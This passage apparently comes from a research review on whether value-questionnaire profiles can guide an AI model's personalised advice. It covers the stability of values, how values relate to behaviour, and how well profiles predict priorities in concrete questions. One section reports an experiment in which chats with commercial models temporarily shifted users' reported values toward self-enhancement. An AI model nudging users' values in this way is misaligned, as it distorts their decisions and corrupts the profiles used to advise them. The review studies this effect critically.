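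This estimate is rough, and the people sampled may have had unusually stable values. Leijen and colleagues included only people who had answered in all seven waves, about a quarter of the original panel. These participants were 50 years old on average at the start.

The German data fit the same reading. Smallenbroek and colleagues found that differences between people accounted for 55 to 58% of the variation in scores among the activists and 45 to 50% in the general population. They treat the rest, which is variation in each person's scores from year to year, as change within people, and conclude that values keep developing throughout adulthood. The averages support that conclusion, since conservation rose and self-enhancement fell in both panels. But the year-to-year variation also includes measurement error, and people's individual trends over time explained only about 3 to 10% of the total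 variation, so most of the fluctuation in a person's scores was not a steady change in any direction.

Correcting the correlation shows that Maya's values are probably steadier than her scores, but it doesn't change the scores the assistant has stored in her profile.

### Whose values change most, and which

Younger people's profiles go out of date sooner, and one completed at 21 is a poor basis for advice at 33. The Dutch participants born between 1980 and 1992 were 21 on average in 2008. Their 12-year correlation was 0.34, compared with 0.47 for those born between 1946 and 1964. The median correlation between a person's own two orderings was 0.51 in the younger group and 0.72 in the older one.

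Values also tend to be more stable when they are more important to the person. Lake and colleagues used quantile correlations, which estimate how closely two sets of scores are related at different points in their distribution. Around the 80th percentile of importance, the two-year correlations averaged 0.77, as high as those for personality traits. Around the 20th percentile, they averaged only about 0.35. For the value "power through resources", the correlations were 0.92 and 0.25, respectively. Lake and colleagues suggest that people act on their most important values in many situations, and that each act strengthens the value.

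This should help a system like Poole and Jahanbakhsh's, which acts on a user's highest scores. It helps Maya less, because her top value, caring for close people, was one of the exceptions, with a correlation of 0.50 at both ends. The correlation also did not increase for being dependable, and it hardly increased for societal security. Lake and colleagues think social norms push everyone to be kind and reliable, so acting that way does little to strengthen a person's own commitment to those values.

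The percentiles also compare people with one another. A man at the 80th percentile for power through resources cares more about wealth than most people do, but he may still rank it below half of his other values. The scoring could also make the relationship look stronger at the top than it is. Scores ran from 0.25 to 4, and a value picked equally often as most and least important got 1, so the range above 1 is four times as wide as the range below it. Lake and colleagues did find a similar pattern when they compared best–worst scores with ordinary ratings from the same people, so the pattern is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

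### After a major life event

Maya's father fell after she completed the questionnaire but before she asked her question, so her values may have changed in between. *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) combined 35 studies of how values change after events such as war, emigration, the birth of a child, starting work or an economic crisis. The average change was small, at 0.33 standard deviations. Conservation values changed most, by 0.94 standard deviations after war or terrorist attacks and 0.79 after economic upheaval, but these figures come from only three and two samples respectively.

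The meta-analysis can't show how an event affects the order of a particular person's values. Its average changes are positive for all four broad values, including 0.40 for conservation and 0.30 for openness to change, which are supposed to be opposites. Pop and David did not predict a direction, so the figures probably measure how far scores moved, not in which direction. The passage of time alone produced changes of 0.28 to 0.46, about as large as those after most events. Pop and David also consider the results too varied across studies for a single overall effect. None of their event categories covers a parent's illness.

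Some value changes after an event fade quickly. Vecchione describes an Australian panel in which conservation rose after the pandemic began and then fell slightly by the end of 2020, while openness to change fell and then recovered. In a Polish panel, several values, including personal security and caring, were higher two weeks into the first lockdown than nine months earlier, but most of the increase was gone after another two weeks. If Maya had retaken the questionnaire on the day her father went into hospital, the assistant might have stored a reaction that lasted only two weeks.

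### Values in general and values in the moment

Some of the variation between sittings may reflect the situation in which people answered. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes value traits from value states. A value trait is how important a value is to a person in general, and a value state is how important it is to her during a particular activity. Someone with a strong benevolence trait responds more readily when a situation calls for benevolence, but she doesn't act benevolently all day.

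In *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2018) prompted 374 people on their mobile devices seven times a day for a week. Each time, participants reported what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and how important each of nine values had been to them while doing it. Across the 13,873 activities analysed, the typical order of importance in the moment differed substantially from the order in people's general values. The researchers concluded that value states, meaning how important values are to a person at a given moment, depend more on the situation than on the person's general priorities.

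That is a reason not to read a profile as a description of what a user wants right now. But in a random quarter of an hour, people are mostly cooking, commuting or studying, and their deeper priorities have little influence on those activities. The participants were also mostly women in their early twenties. Maya's decision about moving four hours away from her frail father will affect her for years, so her general values are more relevant to it than what mattered to her while she was packing his hospital bag.

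The evidence for Schwartz's circle comes mainly from comparing different people, so an assistant shouldn't assume that when tradition becomes more important to Maya, stimulation becomes less important to her.

*Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical structure* (Skimina, 2020) gives an example. People who engage in religious practices more often tend to rate tradition, but not caring for close people, as more important. Yet while people are engaged in a religious practice, caring for close people matters more to them than at other times, perhaps because they are praying for their families. An assistant that knew only the pattern between people would link a user's prayers to traditionalism and miss that she might be praying because she is worried about her father.

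Vecchione's results support the same conclusion. At each sitting, people who scored higher on conservation tended to score lower on openness to change (correlations of −0.62 and −0.67), but changes in the two values over the 100 days were not significantly related. These results aren't fully comparable, because the correlations used centred scores, which make correlations between values more negative, and the analysis of change used raw scores. With 187 people, the study could also have missed a moderate relationship between the changes.

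Other evidence fits Schwartz's circle better. *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states* (Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle, 2021) compared the structures of traits and states, each between people and within them. Participants completed the PVQ-RR and a week of prompts on up to three occasions, five to seven weeks apart. All four structures were stable and resembled the circle to some degree. In the 2018 analysis, value states formed the circle only during activities that people had chosen freely.

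The circle therefore gives a reasonable first guess about a user's trade-offs, but it is a poor rule for updating her profile. If Maya says after the fall that her father now matters more to her, the assistant has no good reason to lower her achievement score. She may want the better salary more than before because it would pay for his care.

### When the assistant changes the scores

An assistant can also be a passing influence on a user's answers. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested this with 200 US adults. In each of three rounds, participants read a real dilemma posted online, wrote advice for the person who posted it and then answered 19 items from the PVQ-RR. One dilemma, similar to Maya's, was whether to take a better-paid, more senior job in another city or stay with a partner in the current one.

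Only the second round differed between groups. Three groups of 50 discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Rahman and colleagues had instructed the models to help people think, without recommending anything or arguing for any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Nobody had help from AI in the first or third round.

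Each of the three sets had 19 items, one for each value, and participants never saw the same item twice. Rahman and colleagues calculated a score for personal focus by subtracting the average of the ten items on conservation and self-transcendence from the average of the seven on openness to change and self-enhancement. In a pilot with 100 people, the three sets gave similar results for the four broad values, with an average reliability of 0.76 for a single set. But the average scores for some broad values differed by up to 0.37 points between sets. Rahman and colleagues varied the order of the sets and adjusted for these differences. A developer who gave every user one short form in January and a different one in June, without these precautions, could mistake a difference between the forms for a change in values.

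After the chat, personal focus had risen by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, relative to the group that only read. Increases of this size would move a participant from the middle of the sample to between the 64th and 70th percentiles. By the end of the next task, a few minutes later, the differences from the reading group were between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was statistically significant.

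Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the reading group. Participants' raw scores for self-transcendence, which covers concern for other people, hardly changed. Centring made self-transcendence look lower because their ratings rose overall.

The experiment shows that a short chat can change these scores without mentioning values, but it does not show why. People who chatted spent about four minutes longer on the second round than those who read, so extra time to think may explain some of the effect. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models pass on the individualistic outlook that other researchers have found in the models' output, but the experiment could not test this. The participants were advising strangers, while Maya has far more at stake in her own decision, so the effect on her could be weaker or stronger.

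One difference between the groups remained after the chat. In the third round, participants who had talked to a model varied less in how strongly they favoured some values over others than people in the reading group did, although they had not moved towards the same order of values. Rahman and colleagues can't say how long this difference lasts.

An assistant that relies on a value profile risks basing its advice on scores that it helped to change. Suppose it chats with Maya about the job and then gives her the questionnaire. If her achievement score moves with the rest of self-enhancement, it rises from 0.00 to about +0.54, which puts it above personal security and close to freedom of action. The assistant then stores that score and uses it to advise her. An assistant that keeps inferring her values from their conversations would have this problem all the time.

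Nobody has shown that such shifts build up with repeated use, and in this experiment they faded within minutes. But even a temporary shift can matter, because it comes while the user is deciding. It can also mislead a developer who checks whether the assistant's advice matches profiles that users fill in after a chat. The match may improve because the assistant has changed users' answers rather than understood them better. Comparing those profiles with ones filled in before the chat, and with those of users who had no chat, would help distinguish the two.

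### When to measure again

The Dutch figures suggest that repeating the questionnaire every year or two to keep up with changing values would help less than one might expect. If 0.55 is the share of the variation in a single score that reflects lasting priorities, then dividing an old score's correlation with a new score by √0.55 gives the old score's correlation with a person's present lasting priority. The table shows these correlations and the chance that the old score puts two people in the right order.

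| What the assistant uses | Correlation with present lasting priority | Chance of ordering two people correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One new score | 0.74 | 77% |
| One score from three years ago | 0.71 | 75% |
| One score from 12 years ago | 0.59 | 70% |
| The average of two recent scores, some weeks apart | 0.84 | 82% |

A three-year-old score is almost as good as a new one, because the new one contains just as much error. Averaging the scores from two sittings helps considerably more than replacing an old score with a new one. The exact figures depend on the Dutch questionnaire, and the last row assumes that whatever distorted the first sitting has passed by the second. Still, a developer willing to ask users for 16 minutes should probably split them between two sittings in the first couple of months, and average the two profiles instead of overwriting the first.

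Neither sitting of the questionnaire should come straight after a conversation with the assistant. Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring values before the conversation or independently of it, or checking them again after a delay. Users in their late teens and twenties need more frequent checks than those in middle age.

Repeating the questionnaire is a poor way to find out whether a particular event has changed someone's values. Maya's January and November scores on a value would have to differ by about 1.2 points, the same gap needed between two values, before the assistant could be confident that anything had changed. Pop and David found an average shift of a third of a standard deviation, which is only about 0.26 points. Maya's priorities could change by several times that amount without the retest showing it clearly.

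She probably knows whether the fall has changed what she wants, though, and the assistant can ask her. It should ask before it sets out the arguments for and against the job, because discussing them may change her answer.

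## How well values predict behaviour

Maya's scores could be precise, free of cultural bias and up to date, and still predict her behaviour poorly. If values guide what people do, those who give a value high priority should act on it more often than those who give it low priority. How much more often depends a good deal on which acts researchers study and who reports them.

### Acts chosen to express a value

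One method is to list acts that should mainly express a value, ask people how often they do each one, and correlate the answers with their scores for that value. *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) did this for the ten original values, using common, recurrent acts. It found strong links for stimulation and tradition, moderate ones for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal ones for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence.

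This order doesn't help Maya, whose question involves a conflict between achievement and benevolence. Based on these results, a profile predicts whether a user goes to church or takes up paragliding better than it predicts whether Maya will move away from her father.

*Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) tested the 19 refined values in a similar way on 532 people, most of them students. Thirteen values correlated most strongly with acts meant to express them or a neighbouring value. So the acts broadly follow Schwartz's circle, but the other six values are exceptions.

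Studies like these probably overstate how well value questionnaires predict behaviour. One of the acts used to represent being dependable was keeping promises to friends and family. Someone who thinks of herself as dependable will tend to rate both the value and the act highly, even if her friends would disagree. Van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022), in *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, repeat a warning that studies using such broad self-reports may be linking two parts of a person's self-image, and that values may be less closely linked to concrete acts.

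### Everyday acts

In the first part of their 2019 study, Skimina and colleagues asked 703 Poles how often in the past year they had done each of 209 everyday things, such as washing dishes, visiting a museum or going to a casino. Nobody had chosen these acts with values in mind. About two weeks later, the same people took the PVQ-RR. After adjustment for age and gender, most of the correlations between values and acts were quite weak. Only tradition and freedom of thought had any above 0.30, such as tradition with praying (0.34) and freedom of thought with buying a book (0.32).

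The researchers then combined, for each value, the ten acts that correlated most strongly with it, reverse-scoring those that correlated negatively. The values' correlations with these totals averaged 0.32, or 0.37 without the adjustment for age and gender. Both figures are inflated because the researchers picked the ten acts and tested the totals on the same 703 people, and with 209 acts to choose from, some will correlate with any score by chance.

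It is possible to estimate how much luck could contribute. In a sample of 703, correlations that are really zero typically come out about 0.04 above or below it, and the ten largest of 209 would average about 0.09. The correlation between a value and the total of *k* acts is

correlation with the total = k × r ÷ √(k + k(k − 1) × c)

where *r* is the average correlation between the value and a single act, and *c* is the average correlation between the acts. If the ten acts are unrelated to one another, 0.09 turns into 0.28. If they correlate at 0.1, it turns into 0.20. A value with no connection to anything on the list could therefore still appear to correlate at 0.2 to 0.3 with its ten best acts.

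Tradition and freedom of thought reached 0.45, well above chance, and the acts linked to them make sense. Caring for close people reached 0.31, but its ten acts included writing poetry, using public transport and reading about fashion (a negative correlation). Individually, the ten acts correlated with caring at only 0.11 on average, barely above chance. Skimina and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the list contained no acts of looking after family or friends. They saw a clear pattern for only four of the 19 values: freedom of thought, stimulation, tradition and protecting nature. Their study provides almost no evidence on whether people with Maya's top value act on it.

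The second part of the study used the week of phone prompts that also produced the evidence on value states. The prompts asked about the past 15 minutes, which reduces memory errors. Skimina and colleagues identified the activities that people said they had chosen and during which a given value had mattered unusually much. This shows which acts people connect with a value in daily life, but it doesn't test whether a questionnaire predicts them, because participants rated the value and reported the activity in the same prompt.

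Participants described 4,254 of the 13,873 activities (31%) as imposed by other people or by circumstances. The researchers excluded these, assuming that they don't reflect a person's true values. That is sensible for studying how people act on their values, but someone who wants to predict a user's week has to predict the imposed activities too.

### Money, votes and moral conduct

In a 1996 experiment, Schwartz observed choices directly. Students who had filled in the Schwartz Value Survey divided money between themselves and an unnamed member of their group, and each received what she kept plus what her partner gave her. Cooperating meant giving up a little so that the other person got much more. Schwartz expected students who valued benevolence to cooperate more and those who valued power to cooperate less, so he split them at the median on both values, which gave four groups. Of the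 students high on benevolence and low on power, 87% cooperated, compared with between 35 and 43% in the other three groups.

This is a large difference, and the students had real money at stake. An assistant should consider both sides of a value conflict, since students who prized both benevolence and power were no more cooperative than the rest. But the game made it unusually easy for values to influence behaviour, because it offered one simple choice with small stakes and the two relevant values favoured opposite options. Maya's decision also involves a mortgage, a deadline and her father's opinion.

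Voting is a more natural case. *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries* (Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen, 2024) analysed the reported votes of 20,464 people. Political scientists had rated each party's positions, so the measure of behaviour depended less on how voters saw themselves than most self-reports do. Within countries, the ten values together explained 8% of the variation in how liberal or traditional people's chosen parties were on cultural issues, and 4% of the variation in the parties' economic positions. The cultural figure was 13% among people with a degree and 5% among everyone else.

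Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen conclude that voting is one of the behaviours most strongly associated with values. Of the 209 acts in the Polish study, only religious acts had shown links as strong. They also point out that the influence may run both ways, because people can take on the values of a party they already vote for. If so, part of the link between value scores and votes comes from the effect of voting on values.

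The results for specific moral behaviour are similar or weaker. According to van den Berg and colleagues, correlations between general moral values and particular acts have not exceeded the range of 0.2 to 0.3 in earlier work, and even that may be an overestimate because of unpublished null results. Their three studies compared two questionnaires, one of them the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, with people's reports of behaviour such as volunteering and following COVID-19 rules. General moral values predicted this behaviour poorly, while values worded for the specific context predicted it somewhat better.

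As van den Berg and colleagues note, people can rate every moral value on those questionnaires as equally important, so the scores may not show which value they would put first in a conflict. Centred PVQ scores do show an order of priority. They should therefore predict behaviour better when two values conflict, as in Schwartz's game, though the voting results suggest that the advantage is often modest.

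### What a correlation of 0.3 is worth

A correlation of 0.3 means that differences in value scores account for 9% (0.3²) of the variation in behaviour. If two people are picked at random, the one with the higher score has a 60% chance of showing the behaviour more, rather than the 50% expected if scores and behaviour were unrelated. This percentage comes from the same formula used for stability over time.

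| Value scores and behaviour | Correlation | Variation explained | Chance of ordering two people correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes, economic position of the party | 0.20 | 4% | 56% |
| Votes, cultural position of the party | 0.28 | 8% | 59% |
| Moral values and specific acts, upper end of earlier results | 0.30 | 9% | 60% |
| Votes of graduates, cultural position of the party | 0.36 | 13% | 62% |
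| Tradition and its ten best acts (inflated by selection) | 0.45 | 20% | 65% |

Very high scores are more informative. Suppose that half of all people in Maya's position would stay near their father, and that caring for close people correlates at 0.3 with the inclination to stay. If a user's caring score is one standard deviation above average, the chance that she stays rises from 50% to 62%. If it is two standard deviations above average, which is higher than about 98% of people's scores, the chance is 74%. An assistant that always predicted that users with this score would turn the job down would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

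### Why people with similar scores act differently

Measurement error in the questionnaire explains only a little of the weak correlation between values and behaviour. If a scale has a reliability of 0.70 and researchers record the behaviour perfectly, an observed correlation of 0.30 implies a correlation of 0.36 (0.30 ÷ √0.70) between people's true scores and their behaviour.

Most of the gap between values and behaviour arises in moving from a general goal to a particular act. Van den Berg and colleagues divide this process into four stages, based on an older model of moral decisions. A person has to notice that the value is relevant, judge what to do once other values count too, form an intention and carry it out. Maya might care a great deal about her father without realising that he depends on her for lifts to the hospital. She might realise this but decide that her own freedom matters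 more this time. Or she might resolve to refuse the job and then accept it because the manager is persuasive on the phone. To take an invented figure, if a person had an 80% chance of completing each stage, they would act on the value only 41% of the time.

Which value takes priority can depend on the situation. Van den Berg and colleagues describe a civil servant who generally puts fairness above loyalty and so refuses to issue a friend a permit without due procedure. If that friend and a stranger were drowning and he could save only one, he would almost certainly save his friend rather than toss a coin to be fair. Howes and Gifford (2009), in *Stable or Dynamic Value Importance?*, sent 276 residents a realistic scenario about an environmental conflict and also found that the importance people gave to values varied with the situation.

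A value also has more influence when the choice visibly involves it. In the voting study, people who valued security highly tended to vote for culturally traditional parties, but only when the parties emphasized cultural issues. When parties said little about those issues, the link was slightly reversed.

Habit and social pressure can weaken the link between values and behaviour further. People do many things out of habit, without considering whether their actions serve any value. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that norms obscure the influence of values, because if everyone feels obliged to help a sick parent, people with high and low benevolence scores will behave alike. This would explain why benevolence predicted behaviour so poorly in their study, but the evidence for it is thin. Yang and colleagues report that a later test in four countries supported this explanation only in Italy, and that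 another study failed to replicate it.

Opposite values sometimes lead to the same act. One person may accept a better job out of ambition, and another to pay for her father's care. Skimina and colleagues describe earlier work on such "value-ambivalent" behaviour, in which the positive and negative correlations cancel out, so a correlation near zero can occur even when everyone is acting on their values.

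People also disagree about which act serves a value. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* reports an experiment in which Ponizovskiy and colleagues gave 1,724 people three short scenarios and randomly varied the details. In the first, participants considered hiring an immigrant for an IT job. Some read that he had faced discrimination, others that a former employee had accused him of sexual harassment, and the rest read neither. The second scenario was about sharing a ride with a driver who was either very careful or seemed to have come from a party. The third was about a training course that either required obedience or encouraged challenging questions.

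Participants rated their intention to go ahead on a scale of 1 to 7. The table shows how much the rating changed for each extra point on the relevant value.

| Choice and value | Details suggest that the act serves the value | No such details | Details suggest that it works against the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring the applicant (concern for justice and equality) | +0.52 | +0.32 | −0.39 |
| Sharing the ride (personal security) | +0.03 | −0.70 | −0.56 |
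| Taking the course (following rules) | +0.20 | +0.21 | −0.13 |

People who cared more about justice were more willing to hire the man who had faced discrimination and less willing to hire the one accused of harassment, so the value's effect depended on what they believed about the candidate. The experiment measured intentions in imaginary cases, so it doesn't show how strongly beliefs affect real behaviour. The details also differed in more than their connection to one value, since an accusation of harassment would put off most employers whatever their views on equality. Still, the voting study found a similar reversal outside the laboratory, where people who valued tradition tended to vote for economically right-wing parties in western Europe and economically left-wing ones in post-communist countries.

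An assistant that turns a values profile into a recommendation has to supply its own belief about which action serves a value. If it tells Maya to stay because she values caring, it has assumed that staying is the caring option. Maya may think her father would be better off with a daughter who can afford a good nurse. The assistant can't learn this from her score, but it could find out by asking her one question.

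### Does weak prediction make the scores useless?

Value scores generally predict single acts poorly. That alone does not show that they are of little use to an assistant, partly because a correlation measures something narrower than the influence of values on behaviour.

A correlation depends on differences between people. If nearly everyone cared about their parents and nearly everyone helped when a parent fell ill, the correlation between caring and helping would be close to zero, even if caring was why they all helped. This could well apply to benevolence, which most people place at or near the top of their values. A low correlation would then mean that the score doesn't distinguish Maya from other daughters, but she could still care about her father.

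Values also predict behaviour better when researchers combine many acts, because chance influences on each act partly cancel out. If a value correlates at 0.15 with single acts, and those acts correlate at 0.2 with one another, the value's correlation with their total is 0.28 for ten acts and 0.32 for 50. When an assistant advises someone for years, a value profile might therefore predict her overall pattern of choices better than it predicts any single choice. However, the gain levels off quickly, and it doesn't help predict a decision that Maya will make only once.

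Personality traits have similar limits as predictors of behaviour. Skimina and colleagues cite a study that compared the five broad traits with 200 acts from the same kind of list. The ten strongest correlations for each trait averaged between 0.18 for emotional stability and 0.36 for extraversion. The same calculation on the Polish results gives averages of 0.11 to 0.27 for values. Traits therefore correlate somewhat more strongly with behaviour, but the comparison is rough because the figures for values are adjusted for age and gender. Few psychologists would conclude that extraversion is a useless measure from an average correlation of 0.36 with acts such as going to parties.

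The average may also understate the link among people for whom a value matters most. Lee, Bardi and colleagues, in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, found that the correlations were stronger at higher levels of importance. High scores may therefore be better guides to behaviour than low scores, as well as more stable.

Weak correlations are often good enough for psychologists' purposes. *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors*, for example, uses a meta-analysis to compare the motives behind prosocial and antisocial behaviour. A small correlation found consistently across studies can help explain why some groups of people volunteer more than others. These replies show that values may matter to people more than the correlations suggest, but they don't make the scores any better at predicting one user's decision.

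### When people fail to act on what they value

The sceptic also assumes that an assistant should try to forecast decisions. Maya wants help working out what to do, not a prediction of what she is likely to do, and people often fall short of their own priorities. Suppose another user, Tom, rates caring for close people above everything else but hasn't visited his mother since the spring, because he works late and is tired at weekends. He feels worse each time he puts it off. Philosophers call this weakness of will, acting against one's own judgement of what would be best.

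An assistant that learned Tom's priorities only from his behaviour would conclude that work matters far more to him than family, and it might help him fill his weekends with more work. A questionnaire lets him record that he wants something else. The assistant could then treat the gap between his score and his behaviour as a reason to help him, for example by suggesting a fixed Sunday for visits or helping him leave the office on time. If scores matched behaviour perfectly, they would add nothing to a good record of what he already does.

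This reply means that a weak correlation with behaviour does not by itself refute a value score, and that a profile can be useful precisely where it predicts behaviour badly. But it applies only if Tom really holds the value his score indicates, and his behaviour fits several other explanations equally well.

| Why Tom scores high on caring but rarely visits | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|
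| He wants to go and keeps putting it off | Help him plan visits and keep to them |
| Work or money prevents him | Help with the obstacle |
| He thinks he cares for her better by paying for her flat | Help him earn, or ask whether she would like more visits |
| Another value matters more to him at the moment | Accept his choice |
| The score is too high, through error or self-flattery | Correct the profile |

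The reply depends on the first explanation, and the last would discredit the score. These two call for opposite responses, but a record of Tom's weekends would look the same under either.

Researchers have traditionally checked value questionnaires against behaviour, and a developer would naturally do the same. If people with high caring scores visited their parents no more often than others, that would count against the scale. But if the developer can attribute every mismatch to weakness of will, no behaviour counts against a score. The developer would take Tom's visits as confirmation that he cares and his missed visits as confirmation that he needs help. An assistant working on that principle could pester someone for months about a priority they never had.

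Behaviour other than the number of visits can still help separate these cases. If Tom wants to visit his parents but fails to, he should tend to welcome help. He might accept a reminder, keep it switched on after the first few weeks, or buy a train ticket in advance so that backing out costs him money. If his score is wrong, he has less reason to do any of this. A developer could compare users with high and low caring scores who visit their parents equally rarely, and see whether the high scorers accept such help more often. If they didn't, weakness of will would be a much less convincing explanation.

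None of the studies above ran this comparison, and it could still mislead. Tom might accept a reminder out of politeness or guilt, just as he might have overrated caring on the questionnaire. Keeping it on for three months is better evidence than accepting it once, but even that only shows that he wants to see his mother more often, not that he would put her first if he were offered a job four hours away.

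## Whether a profile predicts what a user wants in a concrete request

To advise Maya, an assistant needs to know which values she wants this answer to put first. Her priorities for the job decision (her situated priorities) may differ from the general priorities that the questionnaire measures. She could generally value freedom of action more than personal security but put security first here because her father may soon need expensive care. If situated priorities usually follow the profile, an assistant can use the profile for kinds of requests it has never seen from her. Otherwise, even precise, comparable and stable scores won't help it much.

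### Ranking values for one question

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang et al., 2026) provides the most direct test. It presents Re3Culture, a dataset built with more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The study aimed to work out how to define a cultural community's values, but its data also show how a person's general values relate to their priorities in particular cases.

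Each participant filled in the PVQ-21 and then chose questions from a pool drawn mostly from chatbot logs and existing research datasets. One question was whether neighbours should press residents to keep their air conditioning at 25°C during a heatwave. Another was whether to accept exam notes from a classmate who expects a favour in return. For each question, participants picked the relevant values from a list prepared for that question, added any that were missing, ranked them, and wrote an answer guided by the ranking. They did this once for their own view and once for what they thought their community expected.

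The values on these lists were phrases such as "keeping participation voluntary", so Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 assign each phrase to one of Schwartz's ten values. They then took pairs of values that a participant had ranked one above the other for a question and checked whether the participant's questionnaire put them in the same order. It did about 53% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

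A person's own profile was a better predictor than the profiles of participants with very different answers, so the questionnaire contains some information about what a person prioritizes in a specific situation. But an assistant that relied on it would get about 47 of every 100 pairs wrong.

The scoring counted only a participant's first-ranked value as more important and treated all the others she had selected as equal. The 53% therefore measures how often the profile picks her top value over another she also considered relevant, which is a demanding test. A profile might be better at predicting which values she would select at all, since someone who cares little about tradition may rarely choose it. That wouldn't help Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system, in which a classifier judges relevance the same way for everybody.

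The values participants selected differed clearly by the topic of the question. Yao and colleagues converted these selections into shares that add up to 1 and averaged them by topic. Conformity had a larger share than self-direction in questions about law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), but a much smaller one in questions about personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361).

These are group averages over different questions, so they don't show that any one person's priorities reversed. Part of the difference may be that questions about law tend to involve rules. Either way, a fixed profile that puts self-direction above conformity fits the typical answer about life choices but misses the typical answer about law, while a profile with the opposite order fits only the answer about law.

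### Is 53% too pessimistic?

The PVQ-21 is short, and its scales had an average alpha of just 0.57 in the European Social Survey, but a perfectly reliable questionnaire would probably have done only slightly better. By the formula used earlier for stability over time, an accuracy of 53% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 between the gap in a person's general scores and the gap in her situated priorities. Dividing by √0.57 to correct for this unreliability raises the correlation to 0.12, which corresponds to an accuracy of 54%. The formula is rough here because it assumes that people on average find the two values equally important.

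The mapping to Schwartz's values is another source of error. One participant justified leaving the air conditioning to personal choice partly by "using resources wisely and responsibly". That could express universalism, which includes concern for nature, or conformity, but GPT-5.4 had to choose one value. Such mistakes pull the accuracy towards 50%. But even if they were so common that the profile could be right only by chance in half of all comparisons, an overall accuracy of 53% would mean 56% in the other half, which is still a weak link.

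The choice of questions is harder to correct for. Language models first screened out questions that did not produce different value priorities from different cultural perspectives. Participants then kept only the questions they rated at least 4 out of 5 for importance in their culture, distinctiveness and realism. The remaining questions are mostly hard cases on which reasonable people disagree. Easier questions might raise the accuracy, but a profile is also least useful for those.

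Many of the questions were also not about the participant's own life. Someone who decides whether neighbours should put pressure on one another is judging how other people should behave. Maya's general values may well have more influence on a decision about her own life. For users' own decisions, the true figure could therefore be well above 53%, but showing that would take a different study. The mix of questions also varied between countries, with Singaporeans choosing questions about religion about two percentage points more often than the four-country average.

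People's stated priorities for a question were much more closely related to their answers. A language model judged 95.3% of the answers consistent with the participant's ranked values, and 84.5% when Yao and colleagues swapped the top two. It judged that only 34.9% of the answers clearly showed the stated order, and 12.5% the swapped order. Much of this consistency comes from the study design, because participants wrote each answer just after ranking the values and were told to follow the ranking. The result still shows that people can state priorities for a single case and write an answer that fits them.

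Those priorities were most alike when the rankings shared both a culture and a topic, and differed more across topics, even within a culture. Yao and colleagues grouped the rankings by culture and topic, so their results don't show how well Maya's priorities for one family decision would apply to her next one.

A related result gives developers reason to doubt questionnaires as a check on personalized models. Yao and colleagues had commercial models role-play members of each culture. The role-play brought the models' answers closer to people's on a second questionnaire, based on Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions, but did not consistently improve the match with people's priorities on concrete questions. On the Schwartz questionnaire, the role-played answers tended to be closer to what participants thought their community valued than to what participants valued themselves.

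### Choosing between two answers

Another way to test a profile is to show users several answers and see whether they prefer the one that fits it. Yao and colleagues' analysis of PRISM suggests this is a poor test. PRISM is a collection of conversations in which 1,500 people talked to various language models, rated the responses and commented on them. Yao and colleagues selected 200 users who each had at least three conversations about values or controversial subjects. GPT-5.4 then classified the reasons these users gave for their preferences in 775 conversations.

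| Reason for preferring a response | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55.7% |
| Factual content | 29.5% |
| Fluency | 17.4% |
| Several viewpoints | 11.7% |
| Agreement with the user's values | 11.4% |

Users could mention more than one reason for preferring a response. They mentioned values in 5.7% of conversations in the quarter where the preferred and rejected responses were most alike in their values. This rose to 15.5% in the next quarter, then fell to 13.9% in the third and 10.4% in the quarter where the responses differed most. Users therefore did not mention values steadily more often as the difference in values grew.

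The 11.4% may understate the influence of values, because a user who calls an answer helpful may partly mean that it took her side. But suppose it is about right, and that values decide 11.4% of choices while the rest have nothing to do with the profile. A perfect profile would then predict

0.114 × 1 + 0.886 × 0.5 = 0.557

or about 56% of choices. A profile that was right about only three-quarters of the value-driven choices would predict 53%. A developer would need thousands of comparisons to tell these two profiles apart, even though one is much better than the other.

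A choice also doesn't reveal the values behind it. Two Singaporeans gave almost identical answers to the question about air conditioning, saying that residents should decide for themselves. One had ranked educating people with facts first and using resources responsibly second, while the other had ranked respect for people's freedom first. Both would presumably have picked the same response from a list, so a developer could not have learned from their choices that their priorities differed.

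### Predicting a person's other survey answers

Value surveys may be better suited to predicting answers to other survey questions. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* To build their dataset, IndieValueCatalog, they converted about 93,000 respondents' answers to 253 World Values Survey questions into plain statements, such as "I don't believe in life after death". For each of 800 test respondents, a model received up to 200 of the person's statements and had to choose the statements that matched their answers to 39 other questions. The researchers ran this test with three different sets of 39 questions.

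The table gives the accuracy when they grouped the possible answers into broad positions.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, nothing about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, demographic information only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's answers | 63.5% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| Most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on other respondents' answers | 74.7% |

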